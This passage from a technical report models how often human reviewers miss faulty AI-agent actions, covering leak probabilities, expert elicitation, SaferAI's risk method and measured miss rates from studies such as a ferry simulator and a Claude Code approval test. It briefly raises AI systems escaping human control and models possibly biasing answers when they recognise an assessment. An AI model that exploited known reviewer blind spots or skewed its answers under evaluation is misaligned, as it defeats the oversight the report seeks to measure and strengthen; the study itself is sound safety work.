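The leak trigger would then fire in 49% of misses, up from 17%. Eliminating over-trust would still be the best single remedy, but it would leave a miss rate of 30.8%, slightly higher than under the old agent with no remedy. The next table gives the same calculations for several values of the leak probability. Its last column is the probability that the evidence was inadequate, given a miss in which the investigator has ruled out high workload and over-trust.

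| Leak | Overall miss rate | Miss rate without over-trust | Evidence inadequate, others ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.5% | 13.5% | 100% |
| 1% | 27.2% | 14.4% | 91% |
| 5% | 30.2% | 17.8% | 68% |
| 20% | 41.2% | 30.8% | 39% |

The leak could later fall again as the reviewer gets to know the new agent. Pooling the data from before and after the change would hide both the rise and the fall. With equal numbers of cases at 5% and 20%, the pooled estimate would be 12.5%, which is wrong for both periods. This example is invented, and nobody appears to have measured how such a leak changes when an organisation replaces the AI system.

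### Estimating a leak

The most direct way to measure the leak probability is to take only the cases in which no listed cause was present and divide the number of misses by the number of such cases. In the model used in *Learning noisy-OR Bayesian Networks with Max-Product Belief Propagation* (2023), an effect's probability depends only on the leak when all its parents, the listed causes, are inactive.

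If the company plants 1,000 test problems, about 280 will reach the reviewer when no listed cause is present. A leak of 5% would produce about 14 misses among these, and a 95% confidence interval for the leak would run from roughly 3% to 8%.

Smaller tests may produce no misses at all. Suppose the company has only 60 cases without a listed cause and the reviewer stopped the problem in every one. The obvious estimate is zero, but a reviewer with a leak of 5% would still have about a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of getting through 60 cases without a miss. Statisticians use the rule of three here: after no misses in n cases, the upper 95% confidence limit is about 3/n. The limit is the leak at which a clean record would have a probability of only 5%:

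(1 − leak)ⁿ = 0.05, so leak ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The limit is 5% after 60 cases without a miss and 1% after 300. To get 300 cases, the company would have to plant more than 1,000 problems, because only 28% of planted problems arrive when no listed cause is present.

The rule requires independent cases with the same miss probability. Sixty prompts that one reviewer answers on a quiet afternoon are weaker evidence than sixty spread over several reviewers and months, because all the results from that afternoon may reflect one good day.

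Entering zero after such a test would be a mistake in any case. Henrion warns that a probability of 0 can have a drastically different effect from one of 0.01. In the table above, for example, a leak of 1% instead of zero changes the overall miss rate by less than one percentage point but lowers the probability of inadequate evidence from 100% to 91%.

The method also depends on knowing that the listed causes were absent. Workload appears in the company's records, but over-trust is harder to observe. If over-trust was present in a tenth of the cases the company believed were free of listed causes, the measured leak would be 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 33.5%, or about 8% instead of 5%. An expert's estimate has a similar weakness if the expert pictures an ordinary day instead of one on which every listed cause is absent.

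Cases without a listed cause can also be used to detect a change in the leak. After introducing a new agent, the company could collect 40 of these cases, which takes about 143 planted problems, and raise an alarm if the reviewer misses six or more. If the leak is still 5%, the probability of a false alarm is 1.4%. If it has risen to 20%, the probability of detecting the rise is 84%. Detecting a smaller rise as reliably would take more cases.

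### Alternatives to one fixed leak

If the leak differs between known contexts, the company can give each context its own value. It can instead add a yes/no context to the model as a cause. For example, "new agent" becomes a fourth cause with a link probability of (0.20 − 0.05) / 0.95, or about 0.16. The miss rate with no other cause present is then 5% for the old agent and 20% for the new one. This works only if the other link probabilities are the same for both agents. If people also over-trust the new agent in a different way, the company needs separate link probabilities for each agent.

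When data are thin, a range for the leak is better than a single value. For the invented reviewer, a leak between 2% and 10% gives an overall miss rate between 28.0% and 33.8%. Each additional percentage point of leak adds about 0.74 points to the overall rate. According to Kaemingk, an error in one parameter has a linear effect on predictions from causes to effects, but its effect on reasoning back from an observed effect usually follows a hyperbola, which can be very steep in places. The same range therefore leaves much more doubt about the cause of a particular miss. In the case shown in the table's last column, the probability that the evidence was inadequate is 84% with a 2% leak and 53% with a 10% leak.

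Díez represents each parameter by a mean and a standard deviation and updates both after every case. Suppose the leak has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of one percentage point. One miss with no listed cause present raises the mean to 5.2%. If the standard deviation is only 0.2 points, the mean hardly moves, and if it is zero, the mean never changes. New cases can only reduce the standard deviation in his method, because he assumes that the underlying probabilities stay fixed. After a long record with one agent, the estimate would therefore be slow to adjust to a new one, and the company would have to increase the standard deviation itself whenever it changes the agent. The method also requires a standard deviation much smaller than the mean, so it is poorly suited to a small leak that is very uncertain.

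An unlisted cause that keeps coming up deserves a node of its own. Suppose incident reviews show that the reviewer often misses problems in commands written in an unfamiliar scripting language. Such commands make up 10% of cases, and they cause a miss by themselves 30% of the time. The new node accounts for a miss rate of 3%, so the company has to reduce the leak accordingly:

remaining leak = 1 − 0.95 / 0.97 = 0.021

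This reverses the calculation that Pradhan and colleagues use to remove a cause. The overall miss rate stays at 30.2%, but the company can now see that a tool that explains such commands could lower it to 28.0%. Leaving the leak at 5% after adding the node would count the same misses twice and give a rate of 32.3%.

In Henrion's work on apple trees, a plant pathologist at first treated cold stress in an orchard and reports of cold stress in the region as separate results of cold winter weather. He later judged that the two were still related once the weather was known. Discussion revealed a hidden variable behind both, whether the region had actually suffered cold stress, and Henrion added it to the network. If a supervisor's misses cluster around one type of command or one hour of the day, that similarly suggests the model is missing a variable.

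### Whether a leak puts a number on ignorance

One objection is that nobody can know how often unknown causes will lead to a failure. On this view, a leak probability of 5% makes a guess look like a measurement, and a modeller can hide a poor list of causes by setting the leak high.

Leaving out the leak is also a guess, because it sets the leak probability to zero, a value that no finite number of successful cases can establish. The company can estimate the leak without knowing the causes behind it by counting misses that occur when no listed cause is present, much as an insurer can estimate how often houses burn down without knowing how each fire will start.

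Poor lists of causes are a fair concern, and the company can use the model to check for them by calculating the share of misses in which the leak trigger fires. If that share is close to half, as it is with a leak of 20%, the company should look for new causes before it spends money on the listed ones.

The insurer's argument works only if the future resembles the record, and a newly deployed AI system has no record. Any leak probability for such a system is therefore a judgement about failures nobody has seen yet. The leak probability for one reviewer also doesn't indicate whether the same unlisted cause would defeat a second check.

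Even then, the company can work out how large the leak would have to be to change a decision. Suppose it would add an automatic check if the reviewer missed more than 35% of problems. With the other numbers unchanged, the overall rate passes 35% when the leak exceeds 11.6%. The company then has to judge only whether the leak for the new agent is likely to be above that value. If it cannot tell, it can test the reviewer on cases with no listed cause present. By the rule of three, 26 such cases in a row without a miss could show that the leak is below 11.6%.

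## Eliciting the probabilities from experts

The invented reviewer's link and leak probabilities have so far been given. A real company that has not yet planted enough test problems to measure how often its reviewer misses problems would have to elicit these numbers from experts, which means obtaining them through structured questioning. The noisy-OR formula needs only four answers here, but vague questions can distort all of them.

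### Choosing experts and defining the states

The company picks four people: an experienced reviewer, a shift manager, an engineer who knows how the agent fails, and a researcher in human factors (the study of how people work with machines). The reviewer's experience is less useful than it seems for estimating how often reviewers miss problems, because they remember the problems they stopped but seldom learn of the ones they missed.

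*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. It observes that experts struggle to give informed judgements without earlier data to calibrate on. The company therefore gives all four experts its incident reports and the results of a few small tests before asking them any questions.

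Next it defines each state so that someone with full access to the records could say whether the state was present. Decision analysts call this the clarity test. "The reviewer was busy" fails the test, because two experts can picture different afternoons. The company settles on these definitions:

- Evidence is inadequate if the screen omits part of the command or any file the command will change.
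- Workload is high if more than 40 prompts arrived in the previous hour.
- Over-trust is present if, at the start of the shift, the reviewer's estimate of the agent's error rate is less than half the measured rate.
- A miss occurs if the reviewer approves an action that a later investigation classes as a problem.

The third definition took the most thought. "Approves without reading" would be easier to observe, but it is part of the miss, so an expert estimating how often it leads to a miss would already be assuming part of the outcome.

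### Wording the questions

Before asking the experts for any probabilities, the company checks that they accept the noisy-OR's premise that each cause can produce a miss by itself. If they think high workload causes misses only when the evidence is also poor, the noisy-OR is the wrong formula.

The lecture slides *Building Bayesian Networks* list three ways to get a probability from a person. The simplest is to ask directly. In a reference lottery, the expert chooses between winning a prize if the reviewer misses the next problem and having a known chance, say 20%, of winning the same prize. The facilitator changes that chance until the expert has no preference, and the final value is the expert's probability. With symmetric bets, the facilitator looks for odds at which the expert would take either side. Odds of 4 to 1 against a miss correspond to a probability of 20%.

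The slides also discuss whether experts have probabilities in their heads at all, citing William Estes's experiments in which people guessed which of two lights would come on. If the green light comes on 30% of the time and the red one 70%, the best strategy is always to guess red, which is right 70% of the time. People instead guess green about 30% of the time, so they are right only 58% of the time. They choose badly, but they have learned the frequencies. This gives some support for asking experts about frequencies they have seen, but less for asking about misses they never noticed.

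The company asks directly, in terms of 100 cases:

- For the leak: of 100 problems that reach the reviewer when none of the three causes is present, how many does the reviewer miss?
- For high workload, in Henrion's version: of 100 problems that reach the reviewer when workload is high and the other two causes are absent, how many does the reviewer miss?
- For high workload, in Díez's version: suppose also that nothing outside the list can cause a miss, so there are no phone calls, no tiredness and no misleading file names. How many of the 100 does the reviewer miss now?

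The second and third questions follow the wording in *Canonical Models*, and their answers should differ by the leak. An expert who gives the same number for both probably has not separated high workload from everything else that can go wrong.

In a 2004 experiment, Zagorecki and Druzdzel tested which kind of question people answer more accurately. People gave more accurate numbers when asked for noisy-OR parameters than when asked to fill in the full conditional probability table, and Díez's questions seemed to work better than Henrion's. The true probabilities were assumed to follow the noisy-OR, so the experiment does not show whether the shorter noisy-OR questionnaire also gives more accurate numbers when they do not.

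Measuring accuracy this way requires a domain where the right answers are known. In a separate experiment on an extension of the noisy-OR, Maaskant and Druzdzel had 25 students learn a fictional domain by playing a computer game, and treated the frequencies in the game as the correct answers. There is less evidence from working networks. *An Empirical Study of the Use of the Noisy-Or Model* points out that the literature widely recommends the formula to reduce the work of elicitation, although there is little evidence of how it affects a network's performance.

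Díez's question may be easier to answer accurately, but the company can check only the answers to Henrion's question against later test results. The company asks both and uses the answers to Henrion's question for the model, after subtracting the leak with the conversion given earlier.

The experts also estimate the probability for one combination, high workload with over-trust, as a check on the noisy-OR formula, which gives 46.8%. If they agree on a probability near 75%, the logistic model would fit their judgement better.

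### Delphi and IDEA

Experts who discuss a question before writing down their own answers tend to follow whoever speaks first or ranks highest. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, avoids this by keeping the experts apart. Each expert answers alone, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts answer again. They repeat this until their answers stop changing much.

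IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", is a modified Delphi process. The experts first make estimates alone, then discuss the results, then revise their estimates privately, and the facilitator combines the revised estimates. The discussion is meant to show whether the experts understood the question in the same way, and they don't have to reach agreement.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, uses IDEA to estimate risks from AI. For each quantity, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The four-part question is meant to reduce overconfidence. The range covers uncertainty about the average rate, not the ordinary variation from one occasion to the next. An expert might be quite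 sure that a reviewer misses about 24% of problems in the long run, even if the reviewer misses 10% on one busy day and 40% on another.

The invented company's experts give these answers to Henrion's question about high workload:

| Expert | First best guess | Second best guess | Second range | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | 10% | 20% | 15–30% | 80% |
| Engineer | 22% | 22% | 10–35% | 90% |
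| Shift manager | 55% | 30% | 20–45% | 70% |
| Human-factors researcher | 25% | 24% | 15–34% | 80% |

The discussion explains most of the gap between the first-round guesses. The shift manager had pictured the end of a night shift, when reviewers are tired as well as busy, but tiredness is already counted in the leak. The reviewer had pictured a good day. After the experts revised their best guesses, the average of the four fell from 28% to 24%.

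The facilitator cannot average the ranges directly, because the experts attached different levels of confidence to them. The facilitator first rescales each range to 80% confidence by multiplying the distance from the best guess to each bound by 80 and dividing by the stated confidence. The shift manager's range widens to 19–47%, and the engineer's narrows to 11–34%. The lower bounds average 15% and the upper bounds 36%. With a leak of 5%, the link probability for high workload is 0.20, with a range from 0.11 to 0.33.

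### Weighting the experts

A plain average gives careful and careless experts equal weight. Roger Cooke's method, often called the classical model, gives more weight to experts whose ranges have proved reliable. The facilitator mixes in questions whose answers the facilitator knows but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, which divide the possible values into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers fall into these bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time in the long run.

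The method compares the observed shares s with these expected shares p over N questions:

D = 2N × ∑ s × ln(s / p)

A larger D means a worse fit. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance, calculated approximately from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The information score is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but is zero if the calibration score is below a chosen cut-off.

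Suppose there are 20 test questions. An expert for whom the true answers fall into the four bins 2, 8, 7 and 3 times has a calibration score of about 0.27, which is respectable. A second expert has five true answers in each bin, so half of them lie outside ranges that should contain 90% of them. This expert scores about 0.00014 and will have almost no influence, however narrow the ranges are.

If the shift manager were that expert and the other three kept equal weights, the average best guess for high workload would fall from 24% to 22%. The gain here is small, and it depends on test questions being similar enough to the real ones. A person who knows the error rates of pilots may not know those of people who approve an agent's commands. The dangerous-command test in Claude Code, described earlier, would make one good question for experts who have not seen its result. But Cooke's method needs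 many such questions, and few miss rates are available for people supervising AI.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls for structured elicitation with calibration. The SaferAI methodology, which shares several authors with that paper, partly does this. Its experts do simple calibration exercises, and experienced forecasters question their reasoning, but every expert has the same weight in the final result.

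### SaferAI's methodology

The methodology is a good example of how AI risk modellers currently turn expert judgement into numbers. Murray and colleagues developed it on attacks in which criminals use AI systems to break into computers. It has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and attack gives 560 possibilities in their example, which they cut down by looking at past attacks, plausibility and the ways in which AI could help.
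2. Break each scenario into quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that each stage succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate those quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI, mainly from historical rates and case studies.
4. Choose an indicator of AI capability for each quantity, usually a benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks.
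5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if a given task were the hardest one the AI system could solve. They do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty.
6. Combine the answers in a Bayesian network and simulate the total risk.

Murray and colleagues tested the third step by sending one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. The researchers conclude that the process works as planned, at least for cyber risks, but a reviewer who misses 30% of errors would catch all three about a third of the time (0.7³).

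The last step uses Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. For each expert and each probability, the modellers fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, to the expert's best guess and range. Each run picks one expert at random, draws one value for every quantity from that expert's curves, and calculates the result. The spread of results over all runs shows how uncertain the total is. Preparing a single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

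None of the six steps concerns a person who supervises the AI system. Experts account for defences by considering which ones would still work against an attacker who uses AI. To represent a supervisor, a modeller would have to add a stage that the harmful action must pass, with P(miss | problem) as the probability of passing it. Murray and colleagues believe the methodology also applies to loss of control, where an AI system escapes human direction, but have tested it in depth only on cyber attacks.

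Their network contains OR gates for alternative routes to the same goal. They set the leak to zero for simplicity, though they acknowledge that they have not listed every route. A zero leak makes the estimated risk too low if the other numbers are right. Workshop participants similarly worried that a model built from a few selected scenarios may give only a lower bound on the risk.

The model accounts for only some of the dependence between probabilities. Each stage's probability is conditional on the success of earlier stages, and a shared cause such as the attacker's skill can have its own node. The model omits other links, such as the possibility that more attackers might try if success became more likely. To keep the model simple, the modellers decided against using copulas, functions that combine separate distributions into a joint distribution with dependence between the variables.

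Touzet and colleagues find that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook dependence between events. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current models assume independent parameters, which is "rarely justified" because an AI system that is good at one stage of an attack is likely to be good at others. They explain that modellers do this anyway because the number of pairs that might be correlated grows quickly, from ten with five parameters to 45 with ten. Modellers would have to elicit each correlation, and uncertainty about it can cancel the benefit of including it. Several of the workshop paper's authors work at SaferAI, so these criticisms come partly from people who built the method.

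### Language models as simulated experts

Few people know both AI and a particular field of risk well, and their time is costly. The workshop participants considered using skilled general forecasters instead, who do well on some estimation tasks but may lack the technical knowledge, or a language model that plays the part of an expert.

Murray and colleagues gave a language model five profiles of cybersecurity specialists, with different backgrounds and habits of thought, and averaged the resulting estimates. The estimates rose with the difficulty of the benchmark task and moved in the expected direction when the attacker or the defences became stronger. The trend in the estimates and the model's reasoning closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts. Estimates based on two benchmarks that measure similar abilities differed by at most 3.6 percentage points.

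These results show consistency more than accuracy, since consistent estimates can all be wrong in the same direction. The simulated experts were considerably more pessimistic than the human experts about AI systems that solve every task in one benchmark of hacking puzzles, and nobody knows which group was right. Jackson and colleagues likewise say that the estimates are coherent and point in plausible directions, but that their absolute accuracy is unproven. They add that the human groups used for comparison disagree with each other.

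Work outside AI risk is also mixed. Jackson and colleagues cite a study by Capstick and colleagues in which language models generated starting distributions for statistical prediction, which experts could improve by describing their knowledge in ordinary language. That method was validated on structured tasks such as clinical classification. A study by Selby and colleagues found that such distributions can be informative but differ between models. It also found that they favour well-documented contexts, and supervision of AI agents is not well documented.

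Estimates from five profiles of one model share errors, so averaging them reduces the error less than averaging five independent estimates would. If each estimate has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average of five has a standard deviation of about 7 points if the errors are independent, but about 14 if they have a correlation of 0.8. Human experts who read the same incident reports also share errors, though probably to a lesser degree.

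Another objection is that the method is circular, because the estimates come from the kind of system whose risks are being estimated. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable models might recognise that they are part of an assessment and give biased answers. The invented reviewer example needs only four numbers, so a language model would save little work. It could help draft questions or suggest causes that the four experts forgot, since a mistake there would not enter the probabilistic model as a probability.

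### Why uncertainty about a miss rate matters

For one reviewer and one problem, the probability of a miss depends only on the average of the uncertain miss rate. If the company thinks the rate is equally likely to be 15% or 45%, that probability is 30%, the same as if the company were sure the rate was 30%.

With two checks, this is no longer true. Suppose the company adds a second reviewer with the same unknown miss rate, and the two reviewers miss problems independently given that rate. If the rate is 15%, both miss 2.25% of problems. If it is 45%, both miss 20.25%. The average of these two results is 11.25%, but squaring the average rate of 30% gives 9%.

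The general formula, for an uncertain rate that applies to both checks, is

P(both miss) = mean² + standard deviation²

In the example the mean is 0.30 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so the result is 0.09 + 0.0225, or about 11.3%. The shape of the distribution doesn't affect the result for two checks, but it does for three. A beta distribution with this mean and standard deviation gives 4.9% for three checks, compared with 2.7% from cubing the mean.

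The extra risk exists even if the reviewers share no screen, workload or training, because it comes from the company's uncertainty about their common miss rate. If the first reviewer misses a problem, that rate is probably on the high side, so the company's probability that the second will miss it too rises from 30% to 37.5% (0.1125 / 0.30). More data about the rate would shrink this effect, but it would not remove the separate risk from conditions that make both reviewers fail on the same day.

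If the two checks are so different that an error in estimating one rate is unrelated to the error in estimating the other, the joint probability goes back to 9%. Between these extremes, for equal means and standard deviations, it is 0.09 + 0.0225 × r, where r is the correlation between the two uncertain rates. For a second reviewer from the same team, r would be close to 1, while for an automatic filter it might be near zero.

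A Monte Carlo simulation gets this right only if each run uses the same drawn rate for both reviewers. Drawing a separate rate for each reviewer gives 9% again. Averaging the experts' estimates before simulating can cause the same error, since estimates of 15% and 45% become a single estimate of 30%. Murray and colleagues avoid this by taking all the values in a run from one expert, so if an expert is pessimistic about several quantities, those pessimistic values can appear together in the same run.

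### Sensitivity analysis

The company cannot refine every estimate, and some hardly affect the result. Sensitivity analysis means varying one estimate at a time across its plausible range and recording how much the result changes. Suppose the elicitation produced the 80% ranges below for the invented reviewer. The last column shows the change in the overall miss rate when the parameter rises by one percentage point.

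| Parameter | Estimate | Range | Overall miss rate | Change per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link, inadequate evidence | 40% | 25–60% | 27.9–33.2% | 0.15 |
| Link, high workload | 20% | 11–33% | 28.2–33.1% | 0.22 |
| Link, over-trust | 30% | 10–55% | 22.0–40.4% | 0.41 |
| Leak | 5% | 2–10% | 28.0–33.8% | 0.74 |

A one-point change in the leak affects the result more than a one-point change in any other parameter, because the leak operates in every case while each listed cause is present only some of the time. But the experts know the leak to within a few points and disagree widely about over-trust. Varying the over-trust link across the range of their estimates therefore moves the result about three times as far as varying any other parameter across its range.

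The ranges also give a rough figure for the total uncertainty. If the four errors are independent, the overall miss rate has a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, and over-trust accounts for about 80% of the variance. If the errors are all in the same direction, as they might be when one pessimistic expert influences the rest, the standard deviation is closer to 14 points.

A parameter can affect the miss rate without affecting the decision. In the earlier example, eliminating over-trust was the best single remedy. The best remedy eliminates the cause that triggers misses most often, and how often a cause does so is the share of cases in which it is present multiplied by its link probability. The leak does not enter into that comparison, so estimating it more accurately could not change the company's choice.

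The value of the over-trust link could change which remedy is best. Inadequate evidence triggers a miss in 8% of cases, and over-trust is present in half of all cases, so removing either would reduce misses equally if the over-trust link were 0.16. The experts' range extends below that. At 0.10, eliminating over-trust would still bring the miss rate to 17.8%, but ensuring adequate evidence would bring it to 15.2%. Varying the other two links within their ranges, one at a time, never changes which remedy is best.

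Jackson and colleagues suggest sensitivity analysis as a partial check on models that nobody can yet compare with real outcomes. If changing a parameter barely changes the result, an error in that parameter matters less. If the variables keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the numbers, the model is at least internally coherent. They note that neither property shows that the model is accurate. They think two models that give different estimates of the size of the damage can still be useful if they rank the remedies in the same order.

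It makes sense to start with rough numbers and refine only the ones that matter. *Canonical Models* shows two programs built for this. The user makes a quick model from a few numbers in QGeNIe, then exports it to GeNIe to refine the full probability tables.

The company next needs to find out whether the link for over-trust is above 0.16. With the 5% leak, a link of 0.16 gives a miss rate of 20.2% when over-trust is the only listed cause present, and the experts' best estimate gives 33.5%. One hundred test problems under those conditions would measure the miss rate with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is usually enough to distinguish the two rates. Over-trust occurs alone in 28% of cases, so the company would have to plant about 360 problems to get 100 of this kind.

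## Estimating the probabilities from observed human performance

Planting 360 test problems takes time, so a company would rather start from error rates that have already been measured. Human reliability analysts have collected such rates for decades, mostly for nuclear plants. Newer experiments with remote operators, doctors and programmers involve tasks that are more like supervising an AI system.

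### Human reliability analysis

A human error probability is the number of errors on a task divided by the number of opportunities for error. Analysts usually start from a nominal value for one type of task under ordinary conditions. They then adjust it for performance-shaping factors, which are conditions such as workload, training or screen design that raise or lower the probability.

The oldest widely used method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Swain and Guttmann published for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1983. An analyst splits a task into small steps and looks up a nominal error probability for each. One table covers people who check others' work. For routine checks, it lists a nominal probability of overlooking an error of 0.1 with written materials and 0.2 without them. THERP also has formulas for errors that depend on one another, which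 matter when there are several checks.

In CREAM, the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method, the analyst rates nine general working conditions. The analyst uses the ratings to determine how much control the person has over the task, and each level of control has a range of error probabilities. The range for "tactical" control, in which the person follows a plan or procedure, is 0.001 to 0.1.

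The NRC's newer method, IDHEAS, divides a task by mental function: detecting, understanding, deciding, acting and coordinating with others. The task fails if any of these fails or if time runs out. This structure resembles the stages of a miss described earlier.

The methods also combine factors differently. Suppose the invented reviewer's 5% leak is the nominal value. High workload multiplies it by 4.8 and over-trust by 6.7, so multiplying by both gives 161%, which is impossible. SPAR-H, a simplified NRC method, has a correction for cases with three or more unfavourable factors, where M is the product of all the multipliers:

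P(error) = nominal × M / (nominal × (M − 1) + 1)

This multiplies the odds of an error by M, so in these cases SPAR-H is a logistic model like the one compared with the noisy-OR earlier. IDHEAS instead adds the effects of most factors. For the reviewer, adding gives 5% + 19% + 28.5% = 52.5%, compared with 46.8% from the noisy-OR and 75.1% from the logistic model.

Nominal values from control rooms may not apply to people who review AI output. *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) points out that most methods assume an operator who controls the process directly. The supervisor of an autonomous system mostly watches and has to take control when the system fails, sometimes without an alarm. Supervisors can therefore make errors that the older tables do not cover, for example through overconfidence in the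 system.

*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) distinguishes two forms of automation bias: overlooking a problem because the system did not flag it, and following wrong advice despite evidence against it. Stein notes that there is little direct evidence on nuclear regulators who use AI to review safety documents, because few do so yet. Even for conventional work, *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu et al., 2025) lists scarce high-quality data and reliance on expert judgement as persistent limits.

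Borrowing a value from an existing method can cause a large error. The paid testers in the Claude Code experiment approved 86.4% of dangerous commands, more than eight times the failure probability of 0.1 that THERP gives for a routine check. The lists of performance-shaping factors transfer better than the numbers, and Cheng and colleagues took some of their factors from existing methods.

### The autonomous-ferry experiment

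Cheng and colleagues measured the probabilities for their Bayesian network in a simulator of milliAmpere2, a small autonomous passenger ferry that crosses a 100-metre canal in Trondheim, Norway. The 32 participants were 16 licensed seafarers and 16 people who regularly played video games.

Participants watched from a simulated shore control room while the ferry ran itself. At some point it stopped to let a boat pass, which left it on a collision course with a second boat. The participant had to notice the danger, switch to manual control and steer clear with a joystick. The researchers varied five factors, each with two levels:

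- Experience: seafarer or gamer.
- Boredom: 5 or 30 minutes of watching before the danger arose.
- Task complexity: one ferry in light traffic, or three ferries in heavy traffic.
- Available time: 20 or 60 seconds from the start of the danger to the collision.
- Warning: the system did or did not ask the participant to take over.

The researchers drew an arrow from a factor to an outcome only if an analysis of variance, a test for differences between group averages, gave a p-value below 0.05. Available time, warning and complexity had a significant effect on how long people took to take over, but boredom (p = 0.16) and experience (p = 0.99) did not. Experience had no significant effect on any outcome, so it does not appear in the network.

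Each table entry is the number of trials with a given outcome divided by the total number of trials under the same conditions. The table below gives the share of trials in which the participant failed to take over before the collision. Such a failure counts as a miss in this report.

| Available time | Complexity | Warning | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | one ferry | yes | 0% |
| 20 seconds | one ferry | no | 25% |
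| 20 seconds | three ferries | yes | 25% |
| 20 seconds | three ferries | no | 100% |
| 60 seconds | either | either | 0% |

If all the conditions are equally common, the overall miss rate is 19%. With three ferries, it is 31%. But the experimenters chose how often each condition occurred, so 19% is not a forecast for a working ferry. If only one danger in twenty left 20 seconds instead of 60, the same table would give a miss rate of about 2%.

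Cheng and colleagues call a takeover adequate if the two boats are still a safe distance apart when it happens. The probability of an adequate takeover was 69% with 60 seconds available and 20% with 20 seconds. Steering could still fail after the takeover, with a probability of 13% in the network.

The results do not fit a noisy-OR well. With 20 seconds available, complexity alone and a missing warning alone each led to a miss in 25% of trials. A noisy-OR without a leak would predict 1 − 0.75² = 44% for the two together, but every participant failed. With 60 seconds, neither condition caused any misses. The other causes seem to have an effect only when time is short, whereas in a noisy-OR each cause acts by itself.

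This is weak evidence against the formula because the numbers are small. Cheng and colleagues do not give the trial count behind each entry, and they acknowledge that the limited data make the probabilities uncertain. Even if an entry of 0% came from eight trials, a true miss rate of up to 31% would be compatible with it. A common remedy is to add one imaginary miss and one imaginary success to each row:

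estimate = (misses + 1) / (trials + 2)

With eight trials, an entry of 0% becomes 10% and an entry of 100% becomes 90%. The method for drawing arrows has a similar weakness. Leaving out the arrow from boredom to takeover time sets the direct effect to exactly zero, but a p-value of 0.16 does not show that there is no effect.

The experiment also excluded failures that happen because the supervisor is not watching. The researchers required participants to keep watching the screens and made sure they could see and hear the warning. The table therefore estimates P(miss | danger, supervisor watching). A model would need a separate variable for whether the supervisor is watching, to cover cases like the Uber safety driver, who was watching television.

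### Experiments with deliberately wrong output

In other experiments, researchers show people AI output with a known fault and count how many let it through. Each result estimates P(miss | problem) for one kind of problem under one set of conditions.

The 2026 programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues gives P(miss | fault that passes the automatic checks) = 43/71, or 61%. If the tasks were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 49% to 72%. Each participant did about two such tasks on average, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

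The Claude Code experiment was much larger, so its overall miss rate is precise to about two percentage points either way. Anthropic also reports how the result changed within a session. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If everything behind the early misses counts as the leak, the link probability for "50 or more earlier prompts" is

(0.95 − 0.83) / (1 − 0.83) = 0.71

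This calculation assumes that the prompts themselves caused the decline. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose the position of the dangerous command at random. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start.

The clearest results by level of experience come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers gave a wrong rating 80% of the time, moderately experienced readers 75% and very experienced readers 55%. When the suggestion was correct, all three groups gave a wrong rating about 18–20% of the time.

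These figures can go directly into a table for P(miss | wrong suggestion, experience). In a noisy-OR with inexperience as the only listed cause, the leak would be 0.55 and the link probability 0.56. The leak is high because it includes every other reason a very experienced reader would accept a wrong suggestion.

| Experiment | Conditional probability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | P(miss \| fault passes automatic checks) | 61% |
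| Anthropic | P(miss \| dangerous command, early in session) | 83% |
| Anthropic | P(miss \| dangerous command, 50 or more earlier prompts) | 95% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | P(miss \| wrong suggestion, inexperienced) | 80% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | P(miss \| wrong suggestion, very experienced) | 55% |

None of these values could replace the invented reviewer's leak of 5%, because none of the experiments controlled evidence, workload and trust together.

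Some medical studies report odds ratios, which give a probability only when combined with a baseline. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 residents on invented breast-imaging cases and found an odds ratio of 0.09 for automation bias at the higher level of training. If less-trained residents follow a wrong estimate half the time, this ratio implies that more-trained residents follow it 8% of the time. If less-trained residents follow it 80% of the time, the figure for more-trained residents rises to 26%. In a logistic model, the ratio becomes a weight of ln 0.09 = −2.4.

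Estimates from observed performance can also be very imprecise. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse after a biased AI response. The odds ratio was 46, with a confidence interval from 6 to 5,868. Such a result supports drawing an arrow from the AI's response to the physician's answer, but it is too imprecise to give a usable estimate of the probabilities.

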